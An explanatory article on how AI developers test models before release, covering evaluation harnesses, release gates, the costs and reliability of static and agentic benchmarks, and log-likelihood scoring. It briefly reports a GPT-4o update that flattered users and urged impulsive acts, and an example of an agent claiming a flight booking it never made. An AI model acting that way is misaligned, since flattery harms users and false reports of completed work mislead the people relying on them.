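# Testing AI models before release: static benchmark suites, agentic evaluations and their error bars

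## What evaluation harnesses and release gates are

Developers of large language models test each new model before releasing it. Much of this testing uses an evaluation harness, which is software that presents test items to a model, collects and scores its outputs, and reports the results. The results go to the people who decide whether to release the model. Ideally, they also have a release gate, which is a rule set in advance for which results allow a release, which delay it and which attach conditions to it.

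In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It later described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff had tested the candidate on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in-house experts had spent time talking to it. Safety evaluations had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small number of ChatGPT users had also tried the candidate in an A/B test, a live comparison with the existing version. OpenAI treated the safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning a bad result would stop the launch. It used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch.

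The question sets gave generally good results and users in the A/B test liked the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April. By that Sunday it was clear that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company began a full rollback the next day.

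Nothing in this account suggests that the test software malfunctioned. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and no set rule for weighing testers' unease against good metrics. Afterwards it addressed a weakness in its release gate that better harness code would not have fixed. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even where the only evidence is qualitative.

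### One item and one task

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions, or items, each of which the model answers without acting on any environment. The documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a widely used evaluation framework, has a simple specimen. Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The dataset holds the target answer, "pantry". (The item belongs to a set on the Sally-Anne test, which examines whether a person can infer someone else's false belief. A model can get this one right just by keeping track of the sweater, since Hannah moved it herself.)

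An agentic evaluation gives the model tools and a task, then scores what the model did or the resulting state of its environment. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the task is to fix the code of a login system that can let someone in when they leave the password field empty.

| | Static item | Agentic task |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A short story and a question | A description of the flaw, the code, and tools for reading files, editing them and running tests |
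| What the model does | Writes an answer | Takes many steps, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last |
| What comes out | A few sentences of text | Changed code, log entries and a record of every step |
| What the scorer examines | Whether the answer agrees with "pantry" | Whether the system now rejects empty passwords, and whether the new code is sound |

The scorer is the code, or the second model, that turns an output into a score. In the sweater example, a language model does the scoring because the answer may run to several sentences, which a plain text match would handle poorly. For the login task, Anthropic lists several scorers, which it calls graders. One test submits an empty password, another submits a null password, and a third check searches the security log for a blocked attempt. Standard tools scan the code for errors, a language model judges its quality, and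 a final check confirms that the agent read, edited and tested files. Anthropic combined these graders for illustration, and adds that most coding evaluations rely on tests of correctness and a rubric for quality.

Evaluators run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that keeps them from affecting the rest of the system. A run is one attempt at an item or task, and a transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. The transcript may not match the final state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent tells the customer that it has booked the flight, but the agent has succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation. A scorer that checks only the closing message would pass the agent even if there were no reservation.

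These terms vary between groups. Anthropic calls a run a "trial", and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same word. That guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Inspect counts repeated runs as "epochs", and its "Task" object is an entire evaluation, including the dataset and scorer. In its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute, NIST, asked the public which further terms the field should standardise.

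"Harness" has two senses. One is the evaluation harness described above. The other is what Anthropic calls an agent harness, the code that turns a model into an agent. It consists of the prompts, the tool definitions, the loop that feeds each result back to the model, and the handling of memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness in this sense. "Scaffold" is a less ambiguous name for an agent harness. The distinction matters at a release gate because an agentic score depends on both the model and the scaffold. If a developer changes the scaffold between two versions of a model, the score can change even though the model is no better or worse.

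### Three questions a gate may ask

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) points out that evidence strong enough for one decision may be too weak for another. So it helps to know which question a gate is meant to settle.

Developers often test whether a candidate model is worse than the one it replaces. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, compare this to unit testing in ordinary software, where programmers check that a change has not broken anything. The absolute score matters little here. If a model loses 20 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after its developer refreshes the training data, something has probably gone wrong. The comparison requires scoring both models the same way. Anthropic recommends a suite of tasks that the current agent passes nearly every time, so that any decline stands out. Tasks that agents once found hard can move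 into this suite when they become routine.

A regression does not always stop a release. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (a system card is the public report on a model's testing), Anthropic disclosed some regressions in how the model responds when users discuss suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed them by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in the claude.ai app. Developers who call the same model with different instructions do not automatically get this fix, because it does not change the model itself.

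A gate may also require that the candidate be good enough for its intended use, and a model can fail this test even if it beats its predecessor. The standard has to come from the use, and general benchmarks seldom supply it. According to Anthropic, Descript built the tests for its video-editing agent around three requirements: the agent should break nothing, do what the user asked, and do it well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a system that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about not letting weak ones through. The same error rates could satisfy the first employer but not the second, so someone has to set the priority before looking at the scores.

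The remaining question is whether the model has a dangerous capability or a dangerous behaviour. For capabilities, developers specify in advance what would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) explains how to turn such a concern into a test. The evaluator identifies the decision at stake, then the threat, then the capabilities an attacker would need from the model, and lastly the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. In its running example, the decision is whether to allow deployment, and the threat is that software developers with no security expertise could use the model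 to attack critical infrastructure, a risk that a test of general programming skill would not measure.

A model may be able to do something harmful but reliably refuse, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing it both with and without its safeguards. If it shows a dangerous capability without safeguards but consistently refuses with them, the developer may be able to offer it safely through its own servers, with suitable restrictions. But releasing the weights publicly would be unsafe, because anyone could then try to remove the safeguards.

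### Ruling a capability in or out

Test results can support a rule-in claim, that the model has a dangerous capability, or a rule-out claim, that the model lacks it. The two claims require very different amounts of evidence.

One success can be enough to show that a model has a capability. *The Illusion of Evaluation* argues that if a model gives actionable help with building a chemical weapon and an expert verifies it, that single case may justify restricting access, even though nobody knows how often the model would do it.

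Ruling out means drawing a conclusion from failures, and the number of failures needed depends on what a mistake would cost. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the requirement from decision theory. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before any testing, that the model is unsafe. A developer who wants the lowest expected cost should release only if the odds after testing are no higher than 1/L. The tests must therefore multiply the starting odds by a factor no larger than

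τ = 1 / (L × O₀).

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.01. In this example, "unsafe" means that the model responds harmfully to 1% of test prompts, "safe" means half that rate, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each harmless response multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99/0.995, which is only just below 1, so it takes 915 harmless responses in a row to bring the odds down to 0.01. If the unsafe rate is one in 1,000, it takes 9,204. At one in 10,000, it takes 92,097, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers out of reach of existing practice.

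Even those numbers assume that the test brings out what the model can do, and often it doesn't. Evaluators try to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, a better scaffold or more computing time. They call this elicitation, and they can rarely be sure they have done enough. Safety evaluations therefore give only a lower bound on risk, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* notes. Ten thousand harmless responses to clumsy prompts are weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who writes good prompts, and adding more clumsy prompts does not help much.

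A developer may be unable to establish whether a model needs stricter safeguards. Anthropic was in this position when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had improved, and the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed the stricter set of safeguards known as ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model did need them, but applied them as a precaution. It ruled out that Claude Sonnet 4 needed them.

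By April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was putting less emphasis on both terms. This was partly because it had changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, to put more weight on an overall assessment of risk and less on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The tests had also become less informative. The model scored near the ceiling on many of the most objective ones, so the company was left with trends across models and the impressions of its own staff, which it called noisy and subjective.

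Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from general release, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so the company offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update, the most important finding fell outside the rules the developer had written beforehand, but Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, acted on it before release.

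### Where the frameworks came from

The best-known evaluation frameworks produce scores and leave the release decision to their users. Their makers had quite different problems in mind.

EleutherAI, an open research group, published version 0.0.1 of its lm-evaluation-harness on 2 September 2021, under the title *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation*. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question. Scores were hard to compare because small details of implementation can change them, and research papers often left out the code needed to repeat their tests. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* presents the harness as the solution because it gives every model exactly the same inputs through the same code.

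Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022. Developers had been reporting results on different benchmarks, so many prominent models shared almost no tests. HELM tested 30 models on a shared set of scenarios. Besides accuracy, it measured properties such as calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, bias and toxicity. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 together with OpenAI Evals, an open-source framework that let outsiders write their own tests and report shortcomings for OpenAI to work on.

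The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests other organisations' models, released its Inspect framework in May 2024. Inspect has interchangeable parts: datasets, "solvers" that get an answer out of the model, and scorers. A solver can simply send the prompt or be a complete agent scaffold with tools and a sandbox, so the same framework can handle both the sweater question and the login repair. An evaluator can switch from one company's model to another's by changing one setting.

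Harbor is the newest and the most specialised. Merrill and Shaw (2025) launched it on 7 November 2025 in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, along with the second version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building a Linux kernel from source. Developers had told them that running agents in containers was slow, that developers wanted to spread the work over thousands of cloud containers, and that every agent framework seemed to need its own connection to every benchmark. Harbor accepts any agent that a developer can install in a container. Developers had also asked for a way to improve their agents, so Harbor can pass run results to training, including reinforcement learning.

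## Choosing a static benchmark or an agentic evaluation for each release question

Some release questions are about what a model writes in response to a prompt. A static benchmark with hundreds or thousands of items can answer many of these cheaply. Others are about what the model does when it has tools and several hours to work, and the direct way to answer them is to run it under those conditions. Such an agentic evaluation costs far more, so developers have good reason to ask whether static scores could substitute for agentic ones.

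### What a test costs

In *PACE*, Carnegie Mellon researchers Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost per item of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 23 benchmarks. The table shows seven of these benchmarks, and the last column gives the number of items multiplied by the cost per item.

| Benchmark | Kind | Items or tasks | Cost of each | Full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming exercises) | Static | 164 | $0.004 | under $1 |
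| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Static | 2,384 | $0.009 | $21 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | Static | 2,870 | $0.051 | $146 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | Static | 28,084 | $0.006 | $169 |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | Agentic | 165 | $0.38 | $63 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports with images) | Agentic | 102 | $1.89 | $193 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports from real projects) | Agentic | 500 | $1.19 | $595 |

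One SWE-bench Verified task costs about as much to run as 200 MMLU questions. The difference is smaller for full benchmarks, and running all of MMLU even costs more than running all of GAIA, but few purposes need all of MMLU. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one research group estimated MMLU scores to within about 2% from 100 items, and another reduced the compute needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. The best comparable reduction for agentic benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5, which comes from keeping only tasks of medium difficulty.

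Agentic tasks are expensive because the agent calls the model at every step, often dozens of times, and each call usually includes a growing record of earlier steps. In *Proof of Time* (2026), raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often made token use grow faster than the limit did. In *AgenticIE* (2025), a plain model and an agent extracted information from the same regulatory documents. The plain model used 3.2 million tokens, cost $18 and took an hour and a half. The agent did the job better but used 38.7 million tokens, cost $313 and took nearly 20 hours.

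Agentic evaluations also differ widely in how many tokens they use. On the general tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 114,000 tokens, 14 tool calls and $0.63 per run. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents up to eight hours per task. The Terminal-Bench team reports that Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens for its leaderboard result and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. Version 4.0 kept 66 of version 3.0's 74 tasks, and its instructions call for five runs of each. If the leaderboard results come from five runs per task, Opus 5 averaged about 20 million tokens per run and Sonnet 5 about 65 million.

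So a developer cannot work out the cost of an evaluation from a price list or token counts alone. In *Claw-Eval*, DeepSeek V3.2 used twice as many tokens as Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much. A pilot on a few tasks gives a better estimate.

Evaluators can save money by stopping a run once its outcome looks certain. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on past agents' runs to predict success or failure from the steps so far. They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, where a full pass with a frontier model cost between $715 and $935 in June 2026. The classifiers could halt about 35% of runs early and were right about 95% of the time. That is good enough for comparing versions during development. The method is less suited to safety tests, because the classifiers are trained on earlier agents' runs and the evaluator is looking for behavior those agents did not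 show.

### Repeatability and timing

A static score can be almost perfectly repeatable. For multiple-choice questions, the harness can read the probability the model assigns to each option instead of asking it to write an answer, a method El Filali and Bedar describe as deterministic. Written answers vary more, depending on the sampling settings and even the type of chip. But the amount of memory in the test machine doesn't affect whether an answer to a chemistry question, for example, is right.

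The computing setup can considerably change a model's score in an agentic evaluation. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model under six sets of limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Overloaded servers can distort scores even more. In *Before They Can Solve*, by NVIDIA researchers Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), one model scored zero while its server was refusing excess requests and 0.347 on a clean rerun. The refused requests weren't marked as errors in the results, so they looked like ordinary failures.

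Static benchmarks are cheaper and more repeatable than full agentic evaluations, so they are better suited to testing every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), with full agentic evaluations kept for release candidates. Even static testing can become expensive when there are many checkpoints. EleutherAI's Pythia project released 2,464 of them, and Hugging Face cites an estimate that evaluating such a series can cost more than pretraining.

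Most early checkpoints also cannot use tools, because a base model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned to follow instructions or write a valid tool call. Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five of them solved nothing. After post-training, the same five families scored between 39% and 81%. The sixth base model, a Qwen model, solved 20%, so an agentic evaluation at that stage would have ranked it first, but its post-trained version came fourth of the six.

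### Can a low static score make the agentic test unnecessary?

Song and colleagues suggest using static questions as a screen, so that developers run full agentic evaluations only where a model is likely to be competitive. For a dangerous capability, this would mean skipping the agentic test when a model's static score is low, on the grounds that a model that fails the knowledge questions cannot do the task. That reasoning holds only if the task requires the knowledge that the questions cover, a low score means that the model lacks it, and the agent cannot get it during the task.

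A static benchmark item can predict success on an agentic task without testing anything the task requires, which makes it hard to tell which items the task depends on. Song and colleagues searched 19 static benchmarks for the 100 items that best predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified. Only seven of those items tested code generation, while 65 tested image understanding, even though SWE-bench Verified contains only text. The researchers' explanation is that nearly all the models they studied could already handle the programming questions, so those questions did little to separate them. Failing an item that predicts success is therefore weak grounds for ruling a model out.

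A low score does not always mean that a model lacks knowledge. El Filali and Bedar describe two faults that lower scores without producing an error message. Many models are trained on conversations in a strict format that marks who is speaking, and they can do much worse if the harness sends the question in another format. The other fault occurs when the prompt is too long and the server cuts off the end, so the model never receives the question. A model may also score low on a hazardous subject, such as pathogens, because it declines to answer and the harness marks each refusal as wrong.

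The premise that an agent can't acquire what it lacks is the weakest of the three. One Terminal-Bench task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Anthropic found that some models start by installing standard data-science libraries, while others write the mathematics themselves. The libraries work if there is enough memory, so an agent may complete the task even if it would fail a written exam on the method. The Terminal-Bench team gives agents open internet access for a related reason, which is that agents show their capabilities best when they have all their tools. An attacker would also have internet access, so a closed-book test can understate what the model would enable the attacker to do.

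A narrower version of the argument holds. If a model cannot produce a valid tool call, it will fail every task in a scaffold that depends on tool calls, and a quick test of tool calls can show this. But the result applies only to the model as tested. The five base models that solved nothing became capable agents after further training, which matters if the developer plans to publish the weights.

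How much a developer should rely on static scores as a screen also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A developer choosing which of 20 checkpoints to develop further loses little by discarding a good one, but one who skips an agentic cyberattack test because of a poor quiz score may release a dangerous model. In the second case, the developer can reasonably use static scores to decide which agentic tests to run first, but not which to leave out.

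### Why a high static score is not enough

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 30 points.

Part of the reason is that small weaknesses add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and no mistake can be undone, its chance of finishing a 40-step task is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. Real agents can often notice and repair a mistake, but a single question doesn't test those skills. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists other ways a model with good static scores can fail as an agent: it may omit a necessary tool call, invent the use of a tool, or drift from the policy it was supposed to follow.

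A static test that seems close to agentic work isn't necessarily a good substitute for an agentic evaluation. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) covered ten models and found that scores on tests of reading long documents correlated only weakly with agentic performance, and hardly at all in coding and tool use, even though agents have to keep track of long records.

### How well static scores predict agentic ones

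Most studies of this question use a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Yu and colleagues compared ten base models' scores on static coding tests with the scores of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval and 0.09 for MBPP, which are both sets of short exercises, and 0.46 for LiveCodeBench. It was 0.76 for a test of predicting a program's output and 0.83 for RepoBench, where the model completes code using other files from the same project.

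The negative figure for HumanEval does not show that models good at programming make bad agents, because it comes from only ten models, built by seven companies with different post-training methods. The paper also notes that scores on the easier tests were bunched: MBPP scores ran from 67 to 86, while the agentic scores ran from 39 to 81. Even so, a developer could not have known beforehand that RepoBench would predict well and HumanEval would not.

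Static items predict agentic scores better when they are carefully selected. In *PACE*, Song and colleagues left out one of 14 models, used the other 13 to choose 100 static items and fit a formula, and then predicted the missing model's agentic scores. They repeated this for every model and four agentic benchmarks. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The method correctly identified the better of two models 84% of the time overall and 79% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from the ones used to build the formula. This warning applies to a release candidate trained in a new way.

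Another approach is to build questions from agents' work. Qin and colleagues turned records of successful runs into items such as "which of these is the best next step?", and scores on these items tracked SWE-bench Verified scores much more closely than MMLU scores did. Yu and colleagues later checked 1,682 of the software-engineering questions and judged 43% invalid, for instance because the official answer was wrong or two options were identical. Even so, the average score on the software questions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified. A test can evidently rank models well enough for choosing a checkpoint even when many of its questions are bad, but its scores don't then support claims about what a model can do.

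Yu and colleagues' own multiple-choice test avoids that problem. They replay a successful run, rerun the software's tests after each change to the code, and find the change that first makes them pass. The model must distinguish that change from three others that failed the same tests. The test's rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.90 when the questions came from that benchmark and 0.87 when they came from another. *AgentVQA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for visual questions about agents' work. Its spatial-planning questions ranked 12 models much as an interactive benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.895. The correlation between *AgentVQA* and GPQA Diamond, a general science test, was 0.59.

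Correlations like these are less useful for a release decision than they look, for two reasons. First, the models can span a wide range of ages. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but notes that almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. A release gate usually compares a candidate with its immediate predecessor or current rivals, and benchmarks are more likely to rank such similar models in different orders. Second, a single general factor accounted for only about half the variation in scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Another factor, much weaker and only borderline significant, separated agentic benchmarks from those for vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored high on it and GPT-5 scored low.

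Small samples also make these correlations uncertain. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined whether MMLU scores predict results on R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are safe. MMLU's correlation with specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly identifies as safe, was 0.85 on the first nine models but 0.16 with 20. Its correlation with balanced accuracy, another R-Judge measure, was 0.71. The studies above mostly rest on 10 to 14 models, so their exact figures could also change a lot with more models.

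### Borderline cases

An agentic evaluation usually differs from a static benchmark in that the model sees the results of its actions before it finishes. Neither the software that runs the test nor its subject determines which kind it is.

Single-turn coding tests such as HumanEval are static, even though the evaluator needs a sandbox to run and check the model's code. The model gives its answer before the code runs and doesn't see the result. If it could read the error message and try again, the test would begin to measure debugging, and with repeated attempts it would be agentic.

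The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can write correct calls to software functions. Song and colleagues class it as non-agentic, while *DecisionBench* (2026) includes its multi-turn tasks among agentic workflows. Both are reasonable because BFCL contains static and agentic items. An item is static if the scorer only compares the model's call with the expected one and nothing happens as a result. It tests whether the model can write a call, but not whether it can handle the result. In an agentic item, the model receives the results of its calls and uses them to decide what to call next.

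τ-bench, in which a second model plays a customer while the agent looks up and changes records, is clearly agentic. A simulated conversation without tools is harder to classify, but each user message depends on the model's last reply, so two runs can diverge. It is best to treat such a conversation as agentic when planning repeat runs and reading transcripts, though it may not need a sandbox.

**Static questions in an agentic framework.** The question about the sweater is still static when it runs in Inspect, even though Inspect also supports agents. It would stop being static if the evaluator gave the model a search engine. GAIA's questions, for example, have short, fixed answers that a scorer can easily check, but they aren't static because the agent has to browse the web to find those answers.

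### Six release questions

Some release questions require evidence from human users. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), researchers compared changes in users' ratings of a coding agent with changes in its scores on agentic benchmarks. The two were moderately correlated when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers caution against taking benchmark gains at face value. For the questions below, either a static benchmark or an agentic evaluation can supply the main evidence.

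| Release question | Harness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the latest training damage the model's general knowledge or mathematics? | Static, on every checkpoint | The question is about answers, and items are cheap enough to repeat the test often. |
| Which of 20 base checkpoints deserves further training? | Static, preferably with items built from agents' work | Most base models cannot operate tools, and an imperfect ranking does little harm. |
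| In chat, does the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that resemble them? | Static | The written reply is the behaviour in question. If the model will also have tools, its actions need a separate test. |
| Does the new coding agent repair software at least as well as the current one? | Agentic, with the same scaffold and resource limits for both | Static coding scores can put similar models in the wrong order. |
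| Does a customer-service agent keep to the refund policy when a customer argues? | Agentic, with a simulated user | The failure may come only after several turns, and it shows in the account records. |
| Could the model carry out a serious cyberattack? | Agentic, with full tools and strong elicitation, whatever the static score | Tools can supply missing knowledge, and knowledge alone does not show that the model can complete an attack. |

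## Running a static benchmark suite

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness puts every static benchmark through the same stages, described on its *Concepts & Architecture* page. The harness builds a prompt from each row of a dataset, sends the model one or more requests, processes the responses, scores them and combines the scores. The example here is an invented physics question, "Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden one in the same room?" The options are "It is colder", "It conducts heat away from the hand faster", "It reflects light" and "It is heavier", and the second is correct.

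### From a dataset row to a prompt

The evaluator describes the benchmark in a short configuration file. If the dataset's columns are called `stem`, `options` and `key`, the file could look like this:

```yaml
task: everyday_physics
dataset_path: my_lab/everyday_physics
test_split: test
fewshot_split: train
num_fewshot: 5
doc_to_text: stem
doc_to_choice: options
doc_to_target: key
formats: cloze
metadata:
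  version: 1.0
```

The three `doc_to` lines tell the harness where to find the question, the options and the position of the correct option. The `num_fewshot` line asks for five solved examples, which the harness draws at random from the training questions by default. The `formats` line sets the layout of the prompt and the kind of request. The harness has four built-in formats, described in its *Prompt Formats* guide:

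| Format | Options in the prompt | What the harness requests | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cloze` | None | The log-probability of each option's full text | The option with the highest value |
| `mcqa` | Listed with letters | The log-probability of each letter | The letter with the highest value |
| `generate` | Listed with letters | A written reply that ends with a letter | The letter extracted from the reply |
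| `cot` | None | Step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | The answer extracted from the reply |

In the `cloze` format, the prompt for the spoon question ends like this, with the solved examples above it in the same layout:

```
Question: Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden one in the same room?
Answer:
```

Adding `--write_out` to the command prints the first few finished prompts, so the evaluator can catch a missing option or a stray line before starting a full run.

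### How log-likelihood scoring picks an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Log-likelihood scoring uses these probabilities directly, so the model doesn't write anything. For a prompt x and an option y made of m tokens, the harness computes

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

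*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by the harness's developers (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), describes how the harness scores each answer option. The harness joins the option to the prompt, leaves off the option's last token and passes the rest through the model once. The output contains a prediction for every position, so the harness can look up the probability the model gave to each token of the option. It adds the logarithms of these probabilities, does the same for the other options and picks the one with the highest total.

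This method shows which option the model assigns the highest probability. A model can rank the right answer above three wrong ones even if it would have written something else entirely when answering freely. The method is therefore useful for base models, which may be able to identify the right answer but not reply in the requested form.

In the `mcqa` format, each option is just a letter. If each letter is a single token, the harness can read all four probabilities from one forward pass.

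### acc, acc_norm and acc_bytes

Each extra token can only lower an option's total log-likelihood, so raw totals tend to favour short options. The harness's `acc` metric picks the option with the highest raw total. The harness also offers several corrections for length, with code on its *Metrics* page. For example, `acc_norm` first divides each total by the number of characters in the option, and `acc_bytes` divides it by the number of bytes.

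Suppose a model gives the four spoon answers these log-probabilities:

| Option | Characters | Log-probability | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is colder | 12 | **−9.0** | −0.75 |
| It conducts heat away from the hand faster | 42 | −14.7 | **−0.35** |
| It reflects light | 17 | −15.3 | −0.90 |
| It is heavier | 13 | −13.0 | −1.00 |

Under `acc`, the model's answer is "It is colder", to which it assigns about 300 times the probability of the correct string, so the item scores 0. Under `acc_norm`, the model's answer is the correct one and the item scores 1.

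Length normalisation can also overcorrect. After "conducts heat away from the", the word "hand" is easy to predict, and a long option with many such words gets a good average whether or not it is true. The `mcqa` format avoids this problem because every answer is one letter long, so `acc` and `acc_norm` always agree.

For plain English text, `acc_norm` and `acc_bytes` also agree, because each character takes one byte in the UTF-8 encoding. They can differ when the options use different scripts. "Moscow" and "Москва" both have six characters, but "Moscow" takes six bytes and "Москва" takes twelve. If their log-probabilities are −6.0 and −7.2, `acc_norm` picks "Moscow" (−1.0 against −1.2 per character) and `acc_bytes` picks "Москва" (−0.6 against −1.0 per byte).

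The same metric name can refer to different formulas in different tools or at different times. An EleutherAI post on normalisation describes `acc_norm` as dividing by the number of bytes, and NVIDIA's evaluation software still calculates it that way, but the current lm-evaluation-harness code divides by the number of characters. A published score should therefore include the formula as well as the metric's name.

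Evaluators can also divide an answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, as OpenAI did for most tasks when it tested GPT-3. EleutherAI rejected this method because models split text into tokens differently, so two models could give every string the same probability and still get different scores.

### From item scores to the results table

The harness now has a 0 or a 1 for every item, and for accuracy it takes the mean. Its *Quickstart* guide shows results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on HellaSwag, a benchmark of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The output has one row for each metric. Here the two rows are turned into columns, with an explanation of each entry:

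| Entry | First row | Second row | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | hellaswag | hellaswag | The benchmark |
| Version | 1 | 1 | The version of the task configuration |
| Filter | none | none | Any processing of the responses before scoring |
| n-shot | 0 | 0 | The number of solved examples in the prompt |
| Metric | acc | acc_norm | The scoring rule |
| Value | 0.2891 | 0.3108 | The share of items the model got right |
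| Stderr | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | The estimated standard error of that share |

Both scores come from the same log-probabilities, yet they are 2.2 percentage points apart.

When a benchmark has several parts, the overall score depends on how they are averaged. Suppose a model gets 50% on a subject with 900 questions and 90% on one with 100. Its score is 54% averaged over questions but 70% averaged over subjects. MMLU's official script averages over questions. According to Biderman and colleagues, averaging over its 57 subjects instead changes results by several percentage points, and researchers often don't say which method they used.

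### When the model has to write its answer

Log-likelihood scoring needs the probability the model assigns to text that the evaluator supplies. Many companies that offer models through an API return only generated text or give very limited access to log-probabilities. Chat APIs also usually take a list of messages instead of a plain string, and log-likelihood tasks can't be run through them, according to the harness's *API Model Backend* guide. The model's developer can still use the method internally, but outsiders may be unable to repeat it.

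Some models reason before answering, but in the spoon prompt the harness reads the probabilities immediately after "Answer:", before the model can reason. The score therefore measures how such a model performs without reasoning, an ability its users will rely on.

In both cases, evaluators usually let the model write a full reply and then extract the answer. The `generate` format includes an instruction to end with "The best answer is" and a letter. A filter then looks for the letter, often with a regular expression (a text pattern such as "this phrase followed by a capital letter"). If the model writes "B, because metal conducts heat well", a strict filter finds no match and the harness marks a correct answer wrong.

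How often regular expressions fail to find an answer varies greatly from model to model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that they failed on 0.1% of MMLU items and 3.6% of GPQA items for Gemma 3 27B, but on 21.8% and 32.4% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A comparison of those two models would partly measure how well they follow formatting instructions.

The rule for comparing the extracted answer with the target can affect the score even more. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its output had to match the target exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the target.

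Leaving out answers that a filter can't read may inflate the score. AthenaBench, one of the audited benchmarks, did this in a task on rating software vulnerabilities, which affected nine of ten models. When the auditors restored those answers and gave them the worst possible mark, the nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points. The worst mark is a harsh assumption, so the true effect may be smaller, but a model shouldn't score higher for giving unreadable answers to hard questions.

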